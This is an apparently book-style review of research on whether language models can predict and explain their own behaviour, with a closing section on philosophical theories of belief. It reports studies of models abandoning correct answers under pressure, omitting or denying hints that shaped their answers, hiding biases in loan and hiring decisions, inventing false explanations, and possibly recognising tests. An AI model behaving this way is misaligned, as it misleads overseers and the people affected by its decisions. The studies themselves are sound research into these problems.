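### Is the forecast about this model or about AI in general?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well language models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, which covered actions such as discrimination, cheating, lying under pressure and blackmail. They used nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

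Their evaluation of sycophancy shows how the method works. A model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. Whenever it answers correctly, a user insists that another option is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its correct answer in each subject. The model also forecasts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates across the subjects. To score well, it has to predict which subjects it gives in on most.

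Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would give in to a user's objections 0% of the time in every subject. A constant forecast can't rank the subjects, so it scores zero. When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objections, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which the other models gave in, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a higher correlation with Llama's behaviour, at 0.37.

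The averages over all nine evaluations show much the same pattern:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| the model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| the model on "capable AI agents in general", from a description | 0.16 |
| the model on itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| the model on "capable AI agents in general", with the exact items | 0.28 |
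| other models on themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 |
| other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the items helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The 0.35 may be inflated because it comes from averaging several models' forecasts, which cancels some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a comparison that avoids this problem, scoring each model's forecasts against one model's behaviour at a time. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.27 with the forecaster's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

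Having its own record didn't give a model an advantage either. When models were given records of how they had behaved in other parts of an evaluation, their forecasts reached 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from the same records reached 0.28.

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model. They used r, the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and c, the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The model-specific share of the reliable variation is 1 − (r/c)². For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56.

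The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, but 0.76 for discrimination. In the discrimination evaluation, models make decisions about loans, jobs and parole for applicants who differ in characteristics such as age, sex and race. There was a lot to predict about the models' own biases. But when the models were shown the items, their forecasts for themselves and their forecasts for AI agents in general both had a correlation of 0.26 with the models' own behaviour.

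The forecasts may still reflect a little self-knowledge. After the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour, forecasts made with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the forecasting model's own behaviour, mainly because of the evaluations of discrimination and sycophancy. That correlation could also come from reading the items well, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

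### The flattering answer

Models that had only a description forecast better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they forecast for themselves were 15 percentage points lower (95% interval 11 to 19 points). For accuracy on exam questions, where a high rate is good, they were 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after they had seen the test results, so it is exploratory.

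The more flattering forecast is sometimes the more accurate one. In one evaluation, an exam gives the highest score for an answer that the model believes is wrong. Models' forecasts of how often they would choose that answer themselves were 2 percentage points too low, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. In scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting somebody die, both forecasts were too low, by 33 points for the model itself and 17 points for agents in general.

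A model may not answer a "would you" question with a forecast. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer questions about themselves with a statement of policy and questions about agents in general with an estimate. If so, Llama's 0% is a professed principle, like the teacher's "I never accept late work", and Llama's behaviour under pressure contradicts it.

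The model might also know that it gives in and deny it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a survey technique for embarrassing questions. The model says how many things on a list it would do, without saying which, and the researchers compare its totals for lists with and without the embarrassing item. The rates they calculated did not correlate with the smaller models' behaviour in four evaluations. The technique therefore didn't reveal any hidden knowledge, though Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

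On four evaluations, the frontier models' forecasts of their own behaviour were only 0.02 better than those of the smaller models, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the frontier models may still have a moderate advantage.

The researchers also couldn't control for test awareness. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios. They may be safe, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The researchers excluded these results because a constant rate leaves nothing to rank. As a result, when a model correctly says it would never blackmail anybody, that prediction isn't counted.

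### Predicting a single response

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, got a more favourable result by asking about one response at a time. For example, they gave a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write, without letting it write the continuation first. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

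The researchers trained each model on 30,000 questions of this type, using its own behaviour as the answers, and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model on the same data about the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it seems to be using information that the data doesn't contain.

| Model whose responses they predict | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
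|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so general ability can't explain the advantage. The advantage remained with more training examples.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without asking it anything about itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour partly followed the change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, they matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

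Some researchers suggest that a model may simulate its response internally and then read off the property it was asked about, such as the response's second character. This would be a narrow kind of self-knowledge, since the model could know what it will do without knowing why. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a further doubt, that a model may predict itself better than another model can because of inherent differences between the two rather than introspection. A model that tends to answer "Fuji" may also tend to answer "u" when asked for the second character of its response, without consulting any information about itself.

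The ability was also limited. Before training, models did little better than always guessing the most common response. Even after training, they couldn't predict properties of longer responses, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. Changing an answer when questioned is one of the tested behaviours closest to an unnoticed bias.

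Later studies disagree about whether models have inside information:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same kind of comparison with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answers.
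- *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies without any special training.

The first of these studies used small models, which may partly explain its negative result. GPT-3.5, the weakest model Binder and colleagues tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

### Reporting habits and weights that training put there

Researchers can also train a tendency into a model and then ask the model about it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of behaviour such as taking risks. In new conversations without these examples, the models could report the new tendency with significant accuracy. Models that had learned to write insecure code could likewise produce the statement "The code I write is insecure".

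The models had learned a habit from examples and could name it, although no example had described it. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, the training may have taught the models the habit and the matching self-description together. In that case, the models could have given the right answer without examining themselves.

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more detailed. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats. They gave each character random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes of the options, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 of each character's choices, without showing the models the weights.

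To find out which weights the models had learned, the researchers estimated them from new choices, much as in policy capturing. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as the character and report how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models used:

| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
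|---|---|---|
| reports from the original models, without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| reports after further training on how to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row covers only characters whose weights the researchers hadn't used in the training on reporting. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose choices the models had not been trained on. The correlations for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best figures are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

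Macbeth's weights were random and the original models failed to report them, so common sense can't account for the reports about him. But Plunkett and colleagues didn't train a second model on the first model's choices and ask it for the weights, so their results don't show that a model has more information about itself than an outsider with the same record of choices. The new characters raise a further problem, because a model relies on common sense when it guesses which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would buy, and another model could use common sense to report the first model's weights.

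The task also avoids one cause of the poor forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Training may well discourage a model from saying that it lies under pressure, but the model has no obvious reason to deny that it prefers high ceilings.

### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, directly changed a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. To find the pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for similar prompts about other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

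A model passed only if it reported the injected thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't infer the answer from its own output. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable.

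In one of the failures, a planted concept affected the model's answer, apparently without being detected. After Lindsey planted "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the detection of planted concepts in large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete things. In a LessWrong post, Macar and Li Yang report that this ability is absent in models that haven't yet been trained as assistants.

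These experiments show that an internal state can sometimes affect what a model reports about itself. But a planted concept is unrelated to the conversation, so it may stand out. If the school's model favours graceful apologies, that preference is part of how it normally processes a request and may not register as unusual. Even if it did, a model that detects only that something is odd couldn't identify the preference for apologies.

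### Is a single response easier to know than a rate?

Blandfort and Pawar propose an explanation for why models can learn to predict single responses but not how they generally behave. When a model reads "Near the summits of Mount", its activations may already favour "Fuji", so training it to give the second letter of its next word only has to connect those activations to the answer "u". But how often the model gives in on law questions depends on many separate computations, none of which contains the overall rate. Training could teach the model that rate only as a fact to remember.

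To compare the two abilities, they trained four models to predict properties of their own single responses, as Binder and colleagues had done:

| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Correlation of forecast rates with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

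The models became much better at predicting single responses, but their forecasts of rates barely improved. The explanation also fits two of Binder and colleagues' results. A model can't compute a whole film review before it starts writing, which would explain why it can't predict one. If a model's forecasts come from the same computation as its responses, the forecasts should change when its behaviour changes, as GPT-4o's did.

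Another result fits less well. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, they asked about each item separately and averaged the answers. These questions were also about single responses, so the training should have helped. But the correlation rose only from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama, and it fell from 0.20 to 0.14 for Gemma. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that these forecasts already used whatever the activations contained, and that the obstacle was random variation in the responses. A simpler explanation is that training a model to predict one kind of property doesn't teach it to predict others. Binder and colleagues also found little transfer to other tests of self-knowledge.

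Plunkett and colleagues' study raises a further difficulty for this explanation, because models could report the weight they gave to ceiling height even though it affects many choices. The explanation might still hold if that weight is at work in each choice. The researchers asked the models to imagine making a particular choice, which may have brought the weight into the computation. A taste for risk could work in the same way. The rate at which a model does something is different, because it depends on chance and on which situations arise, as well as on the factors that drive each response.

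If this is right, a model might be able to learn to report that graceful apologies sway it, even if it can't say how often they do. Nobody has shown this for a bias that a model was trained to disown. Blandfort and Pawar propose testing their explanation more directly by checking whether an open model's activations contain information about its own rates while it answers, but they haven't run this test.

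### Why training on its own record changes the model

Suppose the school's model grants 70% of gracefully worded requests and 50% of plain ones, and staff train it to report these figures. The same internal numbers produce both its reports and its decisions, so adjusting them to improve the reports can change the decisions too. After training, the model might grant 60% and 55% but still report 70% and 50%, which were its rates before the training.

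Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their own tendency to say yes. They measured this tendency as the gap between how often a model endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer and how often it did when "no" was. After training, every model predicted its own gap much better. Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to about 0.95, and DeepSeek's rose from −0.17 to about 0.72. But the training also changed the gap itself, by about 5 percentage points in Gemma and 27 in Llama.

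Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After this training, the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour in the discrimination evaluation rose by 0.22. But the correlation between Llama's behaviour and the other models' average behaviour also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. Only about 0.09 of the improvement was therefore specific to Llama's knowledge of itself. The training produced no consistent gains across the other evaluations.

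The staff therefore have to measure the model's decisions again after training and compare its reports with the new figures. They could then train it on those figures and repeat the process, but its reports would come to match its decisions only if each round changed the decisions less than the one before. Gemma's reports nearly matched its decisions after one round, but Blandfort and Pawar didn't test whether more rounds would achieve this for a model whose decisions change as much as Llama's.

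## Does a model's explanation name what decided the case?

A model that can't forecast its behaviour might still explain each decision correctly as it makes it. Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the school's model wrote "this is a moving apology, so I will grant the extension", staff would learn about its weakness without testing hundreds of matched pairs. They can rely on the reasoning only if it is *faithful*, meaning it includes the factors that influenced the answer.

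Miles Turpin and colleagues cast doubt in 2023 on whether a model's explanation names what decided its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added cues to difficult reasoning questions, such as attributing one of the answers to an expert or arranging the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right had similarly overlooked the effect of position.

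Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two of them by adding six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

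Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including some released between late 2025 and early 2026. The models acknowledged the hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and their training and model family predicted the rate better than their size did. These rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

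A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. That may be too strong, because a keyword search can't reliably distinguish admitting a hint's influence from merely mentioning the hint, and a final answer normally leaves out most of the working.

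### Hiring decisions

Planted hints are unusual, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) looks for omissions in an ordinary task, deciding which job applicants to interview. The researchers gave models real résumés with names that suggested different races and sexes, and told the models not to discriminate. In simple tests, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

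Karvonen and Marks examined Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning about 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Claude never acknowledged either factor. But its instructions prohibited using them, so citing one would have meant admitting that it had disobeyed. We would expect the same silence whether Claude was unable to report the influence or had learned not to admit it.

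The researchers also tested whether models' internal representations of race and sex contributed to the bias. They took a model's average activations for texts about white people and for texts about black people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They then set the activations for every applicant to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction (if the averages were 2 and 6, the midpoint would be 4), and did the same for sex. This reduced the bias to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test. They could do this only with open models, so the result doesn't directly explain Claude's decisions, but it is good evidence that race and sex can influence decisions of this kind.

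### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of factors. They define an *unverbalised bias* as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model doesn't cite as a reason. A bias in this sense could be fair.

They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. For loans, the procedure was:

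1. Software sorts 2,500 applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each group.
2. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might influence a biased person. For each factor, it writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it or replacing it with its opposite.
3. Another model follows the instructions to produce two versions of an application.
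4. A third model checks a sample of the pairs. The researchers drop the factor unless at least 75% of these pairs differ in little or nothing else that matters.
5. The model under test decides on both versions, starting with about 200 pairs. The number doubles at each stage, and the researchers drop factors that the model openly cites or that are very unlikely to show an effect.

The check in step 4 removed 42% of the factors across the three tasks. It removed résumé length, for example, because the shorter résumé in each pair also left out the applicant's achievements, so either change could have caused a difference in decisions.

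To count as an unverbalised bias, a factor must shift decisions significantly in one direction on McNemar's test, and the model must cite it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. The researchers make the significance test stricter when they test more factors. For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, 84 factors reached this stage. If none had an effect, about four would still pass at the usual level of 0.05, so the researchers divide 0.05 by 84 and require a p-value below about 0.0006.

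One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as decisive, and approved the other, judging that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion in either reply.

The table gives this result and others from the study. The last column is the share of flipped cases in which the model cited the factor:

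| The model favoured | Model and task | Increase in acceptance | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| minority religions | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| minority ethnic groups | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| women | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Spanish speakers | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| formal language | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
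| flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured names associated with black people. All of these effects were small, between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected the models, but they have no direct evidence of this. They tested only software engineering jobs, so the models might favour men for other jobs.

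The method tends to find factors with small effects because models often cite the factors with larger ones. In one test, applicants who lived in the employer's city were 20 percentage points more likely to get an interview, and the model cited location every time.

To test the procedure, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and either hide or state the reason. The procedure detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. This is encouraging, although a bias that a model hides on instruction may be easier to find than one it acquired in training.

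### How many of the flips were chance?

The models' responses varied randomly, so some decisions would have flipped even if both versions had been the same. Between 5% and 20% of pairs flipped in these experiments. If 100 out of every 1,000 pairs about religion flipped, roughly 69 must have flipped in favour of the minority religion and 31 against it to produce a difference of 3.7 percentage points. As with the recruiter's reversals, the flip in the example could have been due to chance.

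Chance flips also make the 12.4% harder to interpret. If religion caused only 37 of the 100 flips, and every citation of religion came from those 37, then Claude cited religion in about a third of the decisions that religion changed, slightly above the researchers' limit of 30%. The true figure is probably lower than this worst case, but the limit doesn't guarantee that a model usually leaves out a factor that changed its decision.

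The result for ethnicity is more secure. Even if 200 of every 1,000 pairs flipped, ethnicity must have caused at least 60 of them, and Claude would have cited it in at most 6% of those. In one of these pairs, the applicant was a janitor who claimed to earn $156,564 a year. Claude considered this income suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when the application called him Caucasian, but treated it as a strength when the application called him African American.

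### Not mentioning a factor and not being able to report it

Nobody asked Claude whether the janitor's ethnicity had affected its decision. If asked, it might have been able to say that it had. A bias that a model doesn't mention is therefore not necessarily an unnoticed gap.

Models can discuss such factors. Grok 4.1 Fast often inferred university applicants' ethnicity from their names and counted it in their favour because it "adds diversity value". Whether a model cites a factor can also depend on the task. Good English influenced some models' loan decisions, though they didn't cite it. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested it in hiring, it raised a model's acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

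When judging loans, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The researchers count this as citing the factor, so their method would exclude a model that falsely denies being influenced. Yet a false denial is better evidence of an unnoticed gap than silence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that used a hint in a question to answer it but denied seeing any hint.

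Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did ask a follow-up question. They had three open models list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. All three normally included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's reasoning, which the model continued as if it had written the reason itself. One version gave a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The other gave a hateful one, that he was human and the model hated humans. Both usually kept him off the list. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" The table shows how often the models admitted the inserted reason across 50 such lists:

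| Model | Plausible reason | Hateful reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When they didn't admit it, the models often invented something respectable, such as wanting to represent a range of scientific fields.

Some of these percentages are probably too low. The researchers appear to have asked the question after every list, including those that still contained the relevant person or thing. DeepSeek-R1 kept it in 44% of its lists despite the plausible reason. If all its admissions came after the other 56%, it admitted the reason for 63% of the lists that left the person or thing out.

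Qwen3-235B followed plausible and hateful inserted reasons about equally often, but admitted using the plausible ones four times as often. It could evidently report an inserted reason, so inability doesn't easily explain why it admitted using so few of the hateful ones. Hao and colleagues also found activity associated with deception and flattery in the models while they were inventing explanations. This is consistent with the models hiding their real reasons, but it is only a correlation.

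A model can report an inserted reason more easily than a bias, because the reason is already in words. Claude's reasoning about the janitor contained no statement that ethnicity mattered, so Claude would have had to detect the influence some other way.

### What would a follow-up question have to show?

Suppose a bank asks Claude after each decision whether the applicant's religion affected it. Claude could answer "no" because religion didn't affect that decision, or because it has learned to deny such effects. It could also answer "yes" just to agree with the questioner, as in Wu's experiments.

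The bank would learn more if it first used matched pairs to find out which factors matter, then asked Claude about many factors, including some that don't. Suppose ten factors affect Claude's decisions and ten don't. Its answers are informative if it says that eight of the first ten matter and only one of the others does, but not if it says that eight in each group matter. The list should include harmless factors, such as formal language, as well as sensitive ones. A model that correctly reports the harmless factors but denies the sensitive ones probably can report some influences but has a reason not to report others. If it gets both kinds wrong, it more likely can't report them, although it might also have misunderstood the questions.

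As with self-predictions, accurate answers could still come from general knowledge. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) therefore counts a model as introspective only if it describes itself better than another model describes it, and if its descriptions change when its behaviour changes. With an open model, the bank could edit the activations to remove religion's influence, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and sex, and then ask again. If the model still says that religion matters, its answer probably didn't depend on that influence. The bank would also have to check that the edit hadn't simply stopped the model from discussing religion.

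### When the task needs written reasoning

A model can easily judge a résumé first and make up reasons afterwards. It may not be able to do this with a long calculation, where it has to write down intermediate results and use them. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when models need written reasoning to complete a task, they struggle to hide what they are doing from someone who reads it. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on demanding tasks than in screening résumés.

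This is a good reason not to generalise from hiring decisions to everything a model writes. If a model has to calculate a borrower's repayments over ten years, a reader can check the figures, and changing one of them should change the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that reasoning can be necessary for a task without containing everything that influenced the result. A model could calculate the janitor's repayments correctly and still treat his income as doubtful only when he is white. The calculation would contribute to the decision, but his ethnicity would have determined which income the model used.

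*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That is reasonable if "faithful" means that the written steps contributed to the answer. But an explanation can be faithful in this sense and still omit that an applicant's ethnicity affected which steps the model took, which makes it little help to that applicant.

Training models to reason might make them more open about such influences. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues much more often than other models. For cues such as a professor's supposed opinion, the rates were 59% and 7%. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same improvement in loan decisions by comparing QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base model. They found three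 unverbalised biases in each. The reasoning model cited 97.0% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions, and the ordinary model cited 97.2%.

Those two percentages are a weak test, because they presumably cover mostly factors such as income and credit score, which any loan officer would cite. The finding that both models had the same number of hidden biases is more relevant, but it comes from only one pair of models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the improvement may not extend beyond planted cues, which are easier to report than biases from training.

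## Is the real belief the one stated or the one acted on?

Two people could know everything an agent would say and do and still disagree about what it believes. Philosophers debate this using cases where someone sincerely says one thing but acts as if the opposite were true.

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She argues sincerely and often that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks round her class on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A good essay from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, although her black students write good essays just as often. This affects her marking. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to believe that a black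 applicant is clever. Juliet might know all this and be trying to change, in which case she has noticed the gap between her stated belief and her behaviour.

Suppose the school's model tells staff that it never gives way just because someone insists it is wrong. A pupil who has been refused an extension then argues, offers no new reason, and gets the extension. Llama 3.3 70B did much the same in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, predicting that it would never give in and then giving in.

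Juliet's statement is about other people, so it is true however she behaves, whereas the model's statement is about its own behaviour and is false if the model gives way. Calling it a sincere belief wouldn't make it more useful to the school.

### Belief as a guide to action

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called beliefs maps by which we steer. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he proposed measuring a belief by how far someone would act on it. A traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows the right road, but she could walk across a field to ask somebody. The surer she is, the less trouble she will take. Suppose the wrong road would cost her 60 minutes and she would spend at most 15 minutes going to ask. At that point, the cost of asking equals the expected cost of not asking. If p is her confidence in the road:

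15 = 60 × (1 − p), so p = 0.75

This view explains why we care what people believe. The marks Juliet gives affect her students, whatever she says in debates. David Hunter thinks people can be alienated from their own beliefs, as a smoker can want a cigarette and reject that desire. His view implies that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent, even though she judges this belief to be false.

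But this leaves out the side she takes in an argument and what she concludes when she thinks carefully, which also seem to be part of what she believes. Schwitzgebel points out that nobody says, "I believe that black people are intellectually inferior, but I repudiate that belief."

Actions also depend on what the agent wants. The calculation works only if we know how much the traveller minds losing an hour. When the school's model gives in, it may now doubt that refusing was correct, or it may still rate refusing as correct but give more weight to pleasing the pupil. Its action fits both explanations. Yamin and colleagues separate beliefs from preferences by asking a model for its probabilities, so their method of inferring preferences from choices relies partly on what the model states.

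### Do choices reveal preferences?

Economists have a similar theory about preferences. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they choose, without assumptions about their minds. If a shopper buys pears when she could have bought apples for the same money, she reveals a preference for pears. This *revealed preference* approach is attractive because people usually have to give something up when they choose, but not when they merely state a preference. Inconsistent choices can also leave the chooser worse off. Andrews cites research showing that a trader could exploit a language model whose preferences go round in a circle by selling it a series of swaps.

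Amartya Sen objected that choices don't reveal a preference unless we know how the chooser sees the options. In his 1993 example, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. She likes apples but thinks it is rude to take the last one. An economist can remove the contradiction by treating "the last apple" as a different option, but has to know something about manners to do so.

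Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing what they think is right even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Their choice then doesn't show what would benefit them. He thought economists overstated how hard it is to learn from what people say and underestimated how hard it is to interpret what they do.

It is also doubtful whether a language model's consistent choices show a preference that motivates anything. Zhou and Ackerman couldn't reliably get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a LessWrong post about research with Zhou, adds that the quality of the work did change when researchers urged the models to make an effort, gave them a role to play or included signs that the task was harmful. The models could therefore do better or worse work. The researchers suggest that consistent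 choices between pairs of options aren't evidence of values that motivate behaviour as human values do.

### Belief as a commitment

If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky rather than into your own mind. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that you are then making up your mind about the rain, not reporting a discovery about yourself, and that you commit yourself to thinking and acting accordingly. He contrasts this with a patient whose analyst convinces her that she feels betrayed by someone. When she considers whether that person betrayed her, she finds no reason to think so. She can attribute the attitude to herself on the evidence without being able to sincerely endorse it.

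If belief is what we sincerely judge, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent and fails to live up to her belief when she marks essays. Aaron Zimmerman defends this kind of view by arguing that it would be odd to try to argue Juliet out of her reactions, since she already accepts every argument for equality. Schwitzgebel replies that we can still criticise her assumptions about particular students, and that reminding her of the evidence at the right moment might sometimes help.

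In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne rejects another reason for tying belief to speech and conscious judgment. The reasoning is that beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and only the states involved in language and conscious thought may seem sophisticated enough to qualify. He replies, as Schwitzgebel also argues, that much of what people do automatically is intelligent. A logic teacher, for example, can spot a fallacy in a student's homework at a glance.

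The model's denial might also be a commitment. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution only as evidence of what he will do, his record gives him good reason to doubt it. But he also decides whether to keep it. When the school's model says it won't give way, it may be stating a policy, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest.

A commitment matters only if it can affect later behaviour. The gambler can remember his resolution when he passes the casino, but a model in a new conversation has no record of what it told the staff. Its denial can make it firmer with pupils only if whatever produces the denial also influences it when a pupil argues. Its record of giving way suggests that this influence is weak or absent.

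### Reactions that aren't beliefs

Visitors to the Grand Canyon can walk onto a glass platform thousands of feet above the canyon floor. They believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble and want to retreat. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, attributes such behaviour to a mental state separate from belief, which she calls *alief*. A typical alief links three things by association: how something appears, a feeling and a readiness to act. Something around or inside the person triggers all three together. On the platform, they are the sight of a huge drop, fear and an urge to step back.

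Gendler's most persuasive example is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. They poured sugar from a commercial container into two bottles while the participants watched. The participants then labelled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were noticeably reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle. They didn't believe that it contained cyanide, and the label contained no instruction to imagine that it did. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" triggered their reaction despite the "not" before it.

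Gendler also relied on studies in which people seemed to act on ideas they had just read about. In one, participants walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce that result in 2012, when they timed people automatically. Gendler's examples of the glass platform and the sugar bottles don't depend on that result.

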